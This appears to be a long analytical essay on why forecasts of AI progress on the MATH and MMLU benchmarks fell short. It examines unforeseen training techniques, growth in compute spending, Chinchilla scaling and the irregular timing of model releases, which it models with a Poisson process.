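The opposing view is that a forecaster did not need to name the technique to expect fast progress. New algorithms arrive regularly in machine learning, and testing one on an existing model can take only weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that large gains would need new algorithms, and many readers seem to have taken this as a reason to expect slow progress. Cobbe and colleagues made a similar calculation for GSM8K, estimating that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems if researchers relied on size alone, but they treated this as a reason to look for better methods. Eight months later Minerva scored 78.5% with less than a ten-thousandth as many parameters.

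Both views seem right about different parts of the forecast. To set a median, forecasters had to estimate when a new method would arrive and how well it would work, and in 2021 they had little basis for either estimate. A wider upper tail would only have required them to allow for the possibility. They knew that MATH was a few months old, that hardly anyone had worked on it, and that its creators thought existing methods were inadequate. With so much untried, giving almost no probability to a score above 20% required high confidence that no new method would succeed within ten months.

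### Steinhardt's list of possible improvements

In July 2022 Steinhardt and his students tried to forecast the next year's techniques, which makes their attempt a good test of how predictable such gains are. They listed ways to improve on Minerva and guessed how many points each would add. A year later the record stood at 69.6%, and Steinhardt estimated what had produced the rise:

| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 (points) | Estimate in 2023 (points) |
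|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among attempts | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More training text overall | not considered | 2 |
| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3 to 5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| Total | 14 easy to imagine, 21 plausible | 18 |

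The record rose by 19.3 points, and his estimates account for all but a little over one of them. The individual guesses were much less accurate than the total, which came out right because some gains were larger than expected and others did not appear.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study by OpenAI researchers using GPT-4, set the new record with a much better way to choose among attempts. The researchers paid people to mark each step of the model's solutions as right or wrong, trained a second model on 800,000 of these marks, and used it to pick the best solution. This raised the score to 78.2%. But some of the marked solutions were to 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems. The contest did not allow this, so the gain in the table is zero.

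The largest item, 8 points, came from a kind of chain-of-thought training that Steinhardt had not foreseen, because he had been thinking of better prompts. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to practice problems, kept those that reached the correct answer, and trained the model on them. They said they did this only to make it write one step per line, not to teach it anything new. Steinhardt suspected that the training had improved the model anyway, because similar training had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%.

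The 8 points are an inference, since nobody measured the model with and without this training, and the Minerva paper contains some evidence against it. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the smallest Minerva on the solutions that come with MATH's practice problems, and its score fell from 14.1% to about 13%. The same training raised the smallest PaLM from 1.5% to as much as 5.6%. Training on contest solutions apparently adds little once a model has been trained on a lot of mathematics. People wrote those solutions, however, and a model may learn more easily from its own.

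The smaller items are even less certain. Lightman and colleagues tested on 500 problems, which gives a sampling error of about two points either way, too large to confirm an item of 2 points or −1. The −1 is also based on comparing token counts, 1.5 billion in OpenAI's collection and 26 billion in Minerva's, although OpenAI's was more selective and included many problems with solutions.

Steinhardt therefore forecast well without foreseeing the most important technique. He had assumed that several kinds of improvement were available and that some would work. He also had much more evidence than anyone did in 2021. The Minerva paper reported that the middle-sized model produced a correct, properly reasoned solution somewhere among 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, even though voting chose the right answer on only 43.4%. This showed that much of the remaining gain lay in choosing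 better among answers the model could already produce. No such figure existed for GPT-3 on MATH when the contest opened.

### Why technique explains less on MMLU

GPT-4 set the MMLU record of 86.4% with a plain prompt containing five example questions and their answers. It did not write out its reasoning or take a majority vote over several answers, and it had no special training for the test. Chinchilla had set the June 2022 record of 67.5% in much the same way. Steinhardt had listed better chain-of-thought prompting, scientific training and the ability to look up information as possible sources of progress on MMLU, but GPT-4 set the record without relying on any of them.

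Minerva's results suggest an upper limit on what its techniques could have added. On MMLU's 19 scientific and mathematical subjects, PaLM scored 58.7%. Mathematical training raised this to 63.9%, and written working with majority voting raised it to 75.0%. If the other 38 subjects gained nothing, the effect on the whole benchmark would be

(75.0 − 58.7) × 19/57 = 5.4 points.

The same techniques added 41.5 points on MATH. They helped less on MMLU because most of its questions require only a fact or a short inference, and a model that doesn't know which blood vessel supplies the parathyroid glands can't work it out by reasoning step by step. Wei and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, but made little difference or slightly lowered scores on arithmetic problems that needed only one step.

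Larger models may not account for the whole MMLU gain, because a company can also improve its training methods without saying how. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of a GPT-3 model for writing code, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters each. With the same chain-of-thought prompt, the older version solved 14.6% of GSM8K and the newer one 60.1%. That 45-point gain is larger than any gain from voting in their experiments, and it came from changes in training that don't show up in the parameter count. OpenAI published very little about how it trained GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the model's lead on MMLU came from similar changes.

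### How much a technique is worth

Researchers often express the value of a technique as the increase in model size that would have the same effect. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that their verifier was worth about a 30-fold increase on GSM8K. The Minerva results allow similar comparisons on MATH:

| Technique | Model with the technique | Larger model without it | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
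| Mathematical training | Minerva 8B: 14.1% | PaLM 540B: 8.8% | 63-fold |
| Majority voting | Minerva 8B: 25.4% | Minerva 62B: 27.6% | 7-fold |
| Majority voting | Minerva 62B: 43.4% | Minerva 540B: 33.6% | 9-fold |

Mathematical training improved results more than a 63-fold increase in size did, since the small model with that training easily beat the large one without it. Voting helped the smallest Minerva slightly less than a 7-fold increase in size did, but it helped the middle one more than a 9-fold increase did.

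These ratios can mislead a forecaster. They are very large when model size makes little difference to the score, as with GPT-2 on MATH, so a technique that adds two points looks equivalent to an enormous model. The ratios also leave out the computation needed to use the technique. Majority voting needs no training, but making 64 attempts at a problem takes about 64 times as much computation as making one.

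Using that extra computation has since become routine. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of methods for improving models after their main training, concludes that smaller models given more computation when answering can sometimes beat much larger ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats majority voting as the statistical basis of this approach. Anyone who forecast scores from model size alone in 2021 left out this second way to use computation, which later produced 17 of Minerva's points.

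### Reasoning models

Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 once on its own correct solutions and called reinforcement learning a natural next step. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training over many rounds makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released its first "reasoning model" trained this way, o1, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December.

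The record on MATH was already above 90%, so there was little room for the effect to show. It was much clearer on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%. That exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered the survey before o3 was announced.

As with Minerva, a new training method produced a sudden jump in mathematics performance, and most forecasters had expected much less. These forecasters had less excuse, however, because OpenAI researchers had named the method in print in May 2023 and o1 had been available for more than two months when the survey opened. Respondents could see that the technique existed and worked, but they still underestimated how much progress it would bring within a year.

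Forecasters who knew about the technique made different errors on different benchmarks. Reinforcement learning should suit programming about as well as it suits mathematics, because programs can also be checked automatically, yet the same survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was too high.

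## Overlooking the growth of investment

Better training methods and majority voting improve the performance of a model of a given size. A company can also pay for a larger training run. Between 2020 and 2023, the computing power used to train the leading language model grew about sixtyfold. Forecasters who looked only at past scores and dates may have missed this growth and so predicted too little progress.

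If spending keeps growing at the same fast rate, a trend in scores over time already includes its effect, so ignoring investment does not always lead to a low forecast. Overlooking investment explains the low forecasts only if forecasters expected spending growth to slow, or had too few past scores to show a trend. They had very few for MATH and MMLU in 2021.

Forecasters in the XPT badly underestimated spending. Growth in computing power explains little of the June 2022 errors, but it could explain most of the second MMLU error, in 2023.

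### Compute, model size and data

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

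A company with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. An influential OpenAI analysis from 2020 had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. DeepMind's researchers tested this by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and published the results with Chinchilla in March 2022. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, and fitted the formula

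loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is how much the model's limited size adds to the loss, and the third is how much its limited training text adds. These two terms were 0.05 and 0.25 for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. They were 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's total loss was 1.94, compared with Gopher's 1.99, for about the same compute.

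That small difference in loss corresponded to a 7.5-point lead for Chinchilla on MMLU. DeepMind concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Chinchilla outscored Gopher on MMLU even though it cost no more to train. DeepMind tested both models with a few example questions and no written reasoning, so a new way of prompting does not explain the gain either. A forecaster who had known in 2021 exactly how much compute every laboratory would use could still have failed to predict this gain.

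### What forecasters expected companies to spend

Forecasters in the XPT predicted compute spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's analysis with the Forecasting Research Institute, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million. According to Planned Obsolescence, both superforecasters and experts expected about $100–180 million for 2030. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, reaching about $300 million.

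The forecast for 2024 was probably already too low when the tournament ended. The XPT experts' median was $60 million, and the most expensive training run had apparently cost that much already, so they were predicting no growth over the next two years. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, cites a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that the largest run so far, GPT-4's, had cost $60 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and participants could revise their answers until the end of October, but they had no public information about what OpenAI was spending.

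Hadshar quotes the teams' written arguments for these low numbers. Many forecasters multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. They thought the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, and they saw technology companies cutting their budgets. Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models. Others suspected that researchers had been showing off and that their employers would soon stop paying for it.

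Forecasters also had good reason to distrust exponential forecasts. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One team calculated that a run on this trend would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might become affordable also overestimated short-term spending. She thought it quite likely that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. If the XPT teams were right about costs, no published model reached either figure by those dates.

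The argument from DeepMind's Chinchilla result was weaker. Several forecasters reasoned that developers would run out of text to train models above about 100 billion parameters, so they would build smaller ones and spend less. One team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. But if training text grows in proportion to model size, a model twice as large needs four times the compute, and a better training method also gets more performance from each dollar spent on compute. The result was a reason to expect fewer parameters for a given budget, but it suggested smaller budgets only if developers could not find more text.

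Forecasters who expected higher spending pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money AI products might earn. Cotra had considered similar factors in her 2020 report. She assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months, and noted that several technology companies held more than $50 billion in cash. In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she thought this a little less likely. In 2023 she again predicted that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

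Companies rarely publish their training costs, so the cost of the most expensive run is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Metaculus forecasters later predicted a cost of $734 million for the most expensive run. Cotra's figure was about twice the Grok 4 estimate, so it was too high unless a company kept a more expensive run private. By 2025, spending had already passed both the XPT's forecast for 2030 and the superforecasters' implied forecast for 2050.

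Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader of Planned Obsolescence found in the tournament's full report that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and then lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Another reader suspected that people had deferred to the superforecasters' reputation. That is plausible, but the experts may also have found the arguments about budget cuts and scarce text convincing.

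In computing power the error was smaller than in dollars. The superforecasters' forecast for hardware prices, as Hadshar converts it, implies about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2024. Their two medians together therefore imply a largest run of

$35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ = 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is close to the estimates for GPT-4. They expected a run of that size by the end of 2024, and OpenAI had finished one in 2022. (Combining two medians is only a rough guide to what anyone believed. One team also reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data.)

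### Whether the Hypermind crowd made the same mistake

The XPT's spending forecasts are striking, but different people made them, a year after the first Hypermind forecasts. According to *AI Forecasting*, the Hypermind contest had its own questions about compute, including how the largest Chinese experiment would compare with the largest American one, and how much computing power the largest developer outside China, excluding five leading American and British laboratories, would have used.

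On the second of these, Eli Lifland wrote at the time that he was less confident than the crowd that compute would keep doubling about every three and a half months, because he doubted that companies could go on raising their spending so fast. The crowd therefore seems to have expected growth near that pace, which would have meant nearly eighty times as much compute by June 2023. Yet the same contest's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was only 63.4%. The compute question concerned smaller developers, who had more room to catch up, and some people who forecast MMLU may not have answered it. Still, this is evidence that the Hypermind crowd went wrong in translating compute into scores.

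Metaculus forecasters did not underestimate compute at first either. The question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* opened in January 2021. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so GPT-3 took about 3,600. The crowd's median was 16,980, slightly above the result of 13,500, although the crowd may have settled on its final number shortly before the deadline. The result must refer to a date before PaLM's announcement in April 2022, because PaLM alone took about 29,000. Metaculus records later results of 31,700 and then 321,000 for the same question, so the steep increase came afterwards.

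### Compute and the MMLU scores

The models that mattered for the 2022 and 2023 forecasts used very different amounts of compute:

| Model | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (10²³ operations) | Compared with GPT-3 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 | 1 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 | 1.6 times | 60.0% |
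| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 | 1.9 times | 67.5% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 25 | 8 times | 58.7% (science and mathematics only) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | not published | about 200 | about 63 times | 86.4% |

The first four compute figures come from the formula 6 × N × D. The formula gives Chinchilla slightly more compute than Gopher, although DeepMind designed the two to use the same amount. The figure for GPT-4 is much less certain. A commenter on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* estimated 174 in the table's units, using a leaked parameter count and a guess at OpenAI's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates about 210.

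Chinchilla set the record of June 2022 with less than twice GPT-3's compute. How much of its lead that could explain depends on how much extra compute raises scores when the training text and method stay the same, which can be estimated from two families of models. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists two versions of GPT-3 with further training, one with 6.7 billion parameters that scored 43.2% and one with 175 billion that scored 53.9%. After correcting for guessing, the difference amounts to a gain of 0.47 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. For the UnifiedQA models, the gain was 0.90.

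| Change in compute | Predicted score at 0.47 per tenfold | Predicted score at 0.90 per tenfold | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Chinchilla (1.9 times) | 45.8% | 47.6% | 67.5% |
| Chinchilla to GPT-4 (34 times) | 79.7% | 87.9% | 86.4% |

Most of the 23.6-point rise from GPT-3 to Chinchilla came from using compute better. Additional compute accounts for two to four points. Even if the Hypermind crowd had assumed that nobody would ever spend more than OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, that assumption would explain well under half of its 10.4-point error.

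Google trained PaLM with more than four times Chinchilla's compute, but divided that compute between model size and training data as developers had before Chinchilla, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. PaLM beat Chinchilla by only 3.8 points on the science and mathematics subjects.

For GPT-4, by contrast, more compute would explain between 12 and 20 points of a 19-point rise. The range is wide because the two slopes differ so much. Both slopes come from older and mostly smaller models, and unpublished changes in OpenAI's methods may account for some of the rise. But in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt also attributed GPT-4's gain on MMLU mainly to scaling up, and thought he had probably slightly underestimated how much it would help.

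Much of that increase was foreseeable. *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]* reports that the compute used to train AI systems doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021, which means it grew 3.8-fold a year. At that pace, a model trained in June 2023 would use about 63 times as much compute as GPT-3. This matches the estimate for GPT-4, though that estimate is too rough for such a close match to mean much. The trend has held up since. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

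In the summer of 2022, a forecaster could have beaten the Hypermind crowd's revised median of 72.5% without assuming that the trend would continue. Google had already paid for PaLM, and DeepMind had already published a more efficient way to use that much compute. Applying the same two slopes to PaLM's compute, starting from Chinchilla, gives 73% to 77%. The crowd's forecast would therefore have been about right, or too low, if no company had increased its largest budget. OpenAI then used about eight times as much compute as Google had used for PaLM.

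The smooth relationship between compute and benchmark scores was harder to see in 2021 than it is now. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) examined 36 model sizes from 11 families, covering a hundred-thousandfold range of compute, and found that overall scores on MMLU and another large benchmark rose fairly smoothly along an S-curve. It recommends forecasting AI capabilities by extrapolating from compute, a method that would have predicted GPT-4's performance well but Chinchilla's badly.

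### Why compute explains so little on MATH

Investment explains even less of the forecasting error on MATH in 2022. PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute and scored 8.8%, compared with GPT-3's 5.2%. Google then trained PaLM further on mathematical text to produce Minerva. This raised the score by 24.8 points with only about 3% more compute.

Even the smallest Minerva model beat the crowd's forecast. Google trained it with less than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, including the compute for training on mathematical text. A research group with a fraction of OpenAI's 2020 budget could have done the same in 2021 if it had known how.

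Scale mattered more for the 2023 record, which OpenAI set with a version of GPT-4. In Steinhardt's breakdown, a larger model and more training text account for about 7 of 18 points. His forecast had left out the effect of more text because he had considered a larger model trained on the same amount of text, although developers usually increase both.

### More researchers and progress per dollar

Companies also invest in people, and Lifland noted that GPT-3 had drawn many more of them to language models. Steinhardt's list of leading language models gives some support for this. Three of its six entries between February 2019 and April 2022 (Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) appeared in the last five months of that period.

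Growth in the number of researchers fits the 2022 results better than growth in spending on chips does. Researchers had to try something new to build Chinchilla and the smallest Minerva, but they didn't need an unusually large budget for either. This explanation is much harder to test, though, because nobody seems to have counted the people working on these benchmarks, and the companies that hired more researchers were usually buying more chips as well.

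Forecasters may have judged progress per dollar correctly and been wrong only about how many dollars would be spent. Testing this would require the expected and actual spending and scores for each forecast. But the Hypermind contest did not collect forecasts of what the record-setting model would cost, and most figures for the actual costs are outsiders' estimates.

For the actual results, compute can stand in for dollars. MMLU scores rose by 5.0 in log-odds (corrected for guessing) for each tenfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to Chinchilla, but by only 0.8 from Chinchilla to GPT-4. The defence therefore fails for June 2022, when progress per unit of compute was much faster than usual. It could be right for June 2023, when the gain per unit of compute was within the range of the older models.

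The XPT comes closest to having the missing data, because it asked participants to forecast both spending and benchmark scores for the end of 2024. If participants who expected larger budgets also expected higher scores, low spending forecasts probably lowered the benchmark forecasts. If the two forecasts were unrelated, participants were probably not basing their score forecasts on expected investment. Only about 30 superforecasters and at most 21 experts answered the spending question, so this comparison could detect only a strong relationship.

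## The irregular timing of model releases

A benchmark record changes only when somebody publishes a better score, however much companies spend on their models. The record can stay the same for more than a year and then jump on the day a strong result comes out. A forecaster with a good idea of budgets and methods can therefore still miss badly if the jump comes just before the deadline instead of just after it.

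On MATH, the timing of model releases determined whether the crowd's first forecast was slightly too high or far too low, but it does not explain why the forecasts for later years were also too low.

### Flat spells and jumps

The MMLU record moved like this between 2020 and 2023:

| Date | Model | MMLU score | Share of the whole rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | – |
| October 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 12% |
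| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% | 26% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | 18% |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 69.3% | 4% |
| October 2022 | U-PaLM | 70.7% | 3% |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | 11% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 26% |

The benchmark record did not change for 14 months after UnifiedQA, then rose 18.6 points in under four months. In November 2021, before the rise, progress appeared to have stopped.

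(The PaLM score comes from *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), which introduced U-PaLM, a version of PaLM with slightly more training. The date is that of PaLM's announcement. If Google had also published the score by the end of June 2022, the record on the contest's first deadline was really 69.3%, and the forecasters' error was 12.2 points instead of 10.4.)

The record on MATH rose in fewer, larger steps. It stayed at 6.9% for almost sixteen months, from 5 March 2021 until 29 June 2022, when Minerva raised it by 43.4 points. The next step, of 19.3 points, came in May 2023.

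Such jumps are common, though not the usual pattern. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. An algorithm then grouped by shape the 1,079 curves of record scores over time that had at least five entries spread over at least a year. In the largest group, 460 curves (43%), the record climbed fairly steadily. Another 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed flat for a long time before rising sharply. MATH had only two records by the summer of 2022, so it would not have qualified, nor would any benchmark as young as MATH was when the contest opened.

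A flat stretch is also hard to interpret because, as Ott and colleagues point out, it can mean that methods have stopped improving, that researchers have lost interest, or that scores have reached the ceiling. Only about half of the benchmarks they studied had results from three or more dates, so on many of them a record may last because few people are trying to beat it.

### The deadline of 30 June 2022

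Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Minerva on Google's research blog on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the contest's first MATH question. If they had waited until 1 July, the answer would have been 6.9%. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high, and people would probably remember the forecasters as slightly optimistic about mathematics.

The record went straight from 6.9% to 50.3%, so the crowd's median forecast of 12.7% would have been wrong at any deadline. Its forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024 fall in the same gap. A median can easily fall on a value that almost nobody should expect to see.

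The best published score on 29 June also understated what models could do. OpenAI's public model davinci-002 scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it, but nobody had published that result by then. The 12.7% forecast was above the best published score until Minerva appeared, but it was already below the best score that someone could have obtained.

The MMLU result depended much less on the exact deadline. DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, nearly seven months before the actual deadline, and the forecast of 57.1% would have been too high only if the deadline had fallen before that announcement.

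### Steinhardt's release model

In his July 2022 forecast of the 2023 records, Steinhardt estimated the chance that no important model would appear. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records on a broad range of tests: GPT-2, GPT-3, UnifiedQA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. That is about 1.7 a year. He had no proper count of papers aimed specifically at mathematics and guessed 1.1 a year.

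He turned these rates into probabilities with a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random times but at a steady average rate. Suppose every week has the same small chance of a release, whatever happened in the weeks before. At 1.7 a year, that chance is 1.7/52, or 3.3%, and the probability of 52 empty weeks in a row is

(1 − 1.7/52)⁵² = 17.8%.

Dividing the year into ever shorter intervals brings the answer to e^(−1.7) = 18.3%. More generally, if the average number of releases is λ, the probability of exactly k is

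P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

| Releases in the next year | Language models (λ = 1.7) | Mathematics papers (λ = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 33% |
| One | 31% | 37% |
| Two | 26% | 20% |
| More than two | 25% | 10% |

If the two kinds of release were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. Steinhardt thought a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other. He also allowed for new language models whose developers would not test them on MATH, or would not use all of Minerva's techniques. He therefore put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%.

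The model's weakness is that it assumes a constant release rate. The 19-month gap between UnifiedQA and Gopher is consistent with that assumption. At 1.7 releases a year, any given gap has a 7% chance of lasting that long, so there is about a 30% chance that at least one of five would. But three of the six AI models had come out in the last eight months, and none in the year before that. If the true rate had risen to even three a year, the chance of a year without a release was only 5%.

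The next twelve months fitted the model reasonably well. MATH had one new record and MMLU had at least three, but two of the MMLU records came from further training of PaLM, and only GPT-4 was a new large model of the kind Steinhardt had counted.

### A forecast in two parts

The same reasoning would have helped forecasters in 2021. By the end of September, when the contest closed, only three of the six models had appeared, a rate of 1.1 a year. At that rate, there was a 44% chance that no new model would appear in the nine months left before the deadline. The chance of no new MATH record was higher, because a model could come out without changing the record, as Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM did.

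A sensible forecast would therefore have had a spike at 6.9%, for the case in which nothing happens, and a wide hump above it for the case in which something does. If s is the probability of no change and G(x) is the chance that a new record would be no higher than x, the chance that the record ends up at or below x is

F(x) = s + (1 − s) G(x).

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hump be a triangle that starts at 6.9%, peaks at 25% and ends at 70%. The size of the spike then has a large effect on the median and very little on the upper tail:

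| Chance of no new record | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.0% | 55.8% |
| 44% | 18.0% | 54.1% |
| 48.5% | 12.7% | 53.4% |
| 60% | 6.9% | 51.2% |

With a spike of 48.5%, the median equals the crowd's 12.7%, but the 95th percentile is above Minerva's score. A forecaster could therefore have given a low median for June 2022 and still taken a leap to 50% seriously.

The crowd's actual forecast was closer to a single narrow peak, and Hypermind's form allowed only one peak. A bell curve centred on 12.7%, with a 5% chance of a score above 20%, approximates that forecast reasonably well. The last two rows of this comparison use a proper scoring rule that adds up squared penalties over thresholds one point apart, so lower is better.

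| | Spike and hump | Single peak |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 95th percentile | 53.4% | 20% |
| Chance of a record between 9.7% and 15.7% | 3% | 50% |
| Chance of a record of at least 50.3% | 7% | practically zero |
| Penalty if the record stays at 6.9% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Penalty if the record reaches 50.3% | 21.6 | 35.1 |

The single-peaked forecast would have scored better if Google had published Minerva a day later. The two-part forecast scores 1.5 points worse in a year without a leap like Minerva's and 13.5 points better in a year with one. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the two-part forecast was the better choice for anyone who gave the leap more than about a 10% chance.

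Choosing a hump that reaches 70% was easy after seeing the result. Someone who expected the next MATH record to be between 6.9% and 30%, most likely around 12%, could have used the same spike and still had a 95th percentile of only about 24%. Uncertainty about release dates justifies the spike, but how high a score the hump should reach depends on how much a new method might achieve, which Poisson's formula can't estimate.

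### Errors in both directions

Irregular timing alone would make forecasts sometimes too low and sometimes too high, because a forecaster who knows the average pace of progress but not the release dates will expect too much in quiet years and too little in busy ones. Both errors occurred in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed. One record did not change for years although forecasters expected it to, and another jumped in the last months before a deadline.

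The Hypermind forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low. The table gives the date by which the record score had passed each median forecast.

| Question | Median forecast | Record passed it by | Time left before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 30 June 2022 | None |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | December 2021 | Nearly 7 months |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 30 June 2022 | 12 months |
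| MMLU, June 2023 | 63.4% | March 2022 | 15 months |
| MATH, June 2023 (revised) | 64.1% | May 2023 | 1 month |
| MMLU, June 2023 (revised) | 72.5% | October 2022 | 8 months |
| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | 30 June 2022 | 24 months |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | May 2023 | 25 months |

Only the first row, and perhaps the revised MATH forecast, looks like a result of unlucky timing. Chinchilla had beaten the MMLU forecast for June 2023 before the 2022 questions closed, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* points out. The rows are far from independent, since Minerva accounts for three of them. But the chance timing of a release can't explain why a record score passed a forecast two years early.

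Unlucky release timing should also matter less over longer periods, because quiet and busy spells average out. In a Poisson process with an average of λ releases a year, the typical deviation from the expected number of releases over t years is 1/√(λt) of that number. At 1.7 releases a year, this is 77% for one year and 38% for four. The crowd's errors on MATH instead grew from 37.6 points in the first year to 60.1 in the third.

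Irregular timing can still push errors in one direction. When a distribution has a spike at the bottom and a long tail above, its average is higher than its median. The two-part forecast, for example, has a median of 12.7% and an average of 20.8%. If a calibrated forecaster reported medians like this on many benchmarks, the outcomes would average about eight points above the forecasts, even though half of them fell at or below the median. Shortfalls measured in points therefore exaggerate the bias somewhat, and counting how often the record beats the median is a fairer test. In the MATH and MMLU forecasts, the record beat the median every time.

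Steinhardt's calculation also shows that release timing cannot justify the revised MMLU forecast. He expected the record to stay between 67.5% and about 74% only if no new leading model appeared, which he thought had an 18% chance. His forecast therefore put 18% of the probability below 74%, with a median of 82% and a quarter of the probability above 89%. The crowd's median of 72.5% falls inside the range he expected in a year without a new leading model. For timing to justify that median, the chance of such a year would have to be about one half, which corresponds to one release every 17 months, but three had just appeared in five months.

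### Models waiting for publication

A model can be finished months before its benchmark scores are published. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its MMLU score of 86.4% in March 2023. Hypermind's revised questions closed on 14 August 2022, so the model that would exceed the crowd's forecast of 72.5% was finished or nearly finished while people were still forecasting.

At least one contestant learned GPT-4's result many months before the public and skipped the MMLU question for that reason. A reader of Steinhardt's second review thought this contestant should have used the information, since prediction markets are meant to bring out private knowledge. Another reader objected that OpenAI's employees and early testers had promised to keep its results secret, and that betting on a result is a way of revealing it. As long as people with inside knowledge keep that promise,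 public forecasts will leave out some of the best evidence.

DeepMind held Gopher back even longer. It trained the model for 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's specialised chips (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021, *Scaling Language Models*), and published it a year later with an MMLU score of 60.0%. When the contest opened, the record score appeared stalled to outsiders, but a model good enough to beat the crowd's forecast for June 2022 had already existed for about eight months. DeepMind may not yet have tested it on MMLU.

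Secrecy about existing models accounts for part of the surprise on MMLU but none of it on MATH. Google collected the web pages for Minerva's training in January 2022, so Minerva did not yet exist in August 2021.

A constant delay before publication does not by itself make forecasts too low. If every company waited nine months, published scores would run nine months behind the best model, and a trend drawn through them would already include the delay. Forecasters go wrong if they treat published scores as the limit of what laboratories can do, or if the delay changes. Suppose MMLU scores rise by 1.2 points a month, Steinhardt's estimate of the recent pace, and the delay shrinks from Gopher's twelve months to GPT-4's seven. Published scores then gain an extra 5 × 1.2 = 6 points, once, without any faster progress inside the laboratories. Two models from two companies are too few to show that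 delays were getting shorter.

### Steps in 2025 and 2026

More frequent releases make a year without one very unlikely. At six releases a year, the Poisson formula gives a 0.2% chance of none in twelve months, so a forecaster looking a year ahead could practically drop the spike at the current score. The chance of none in two months is still 37%, so a short-range forecast would still need the spike.

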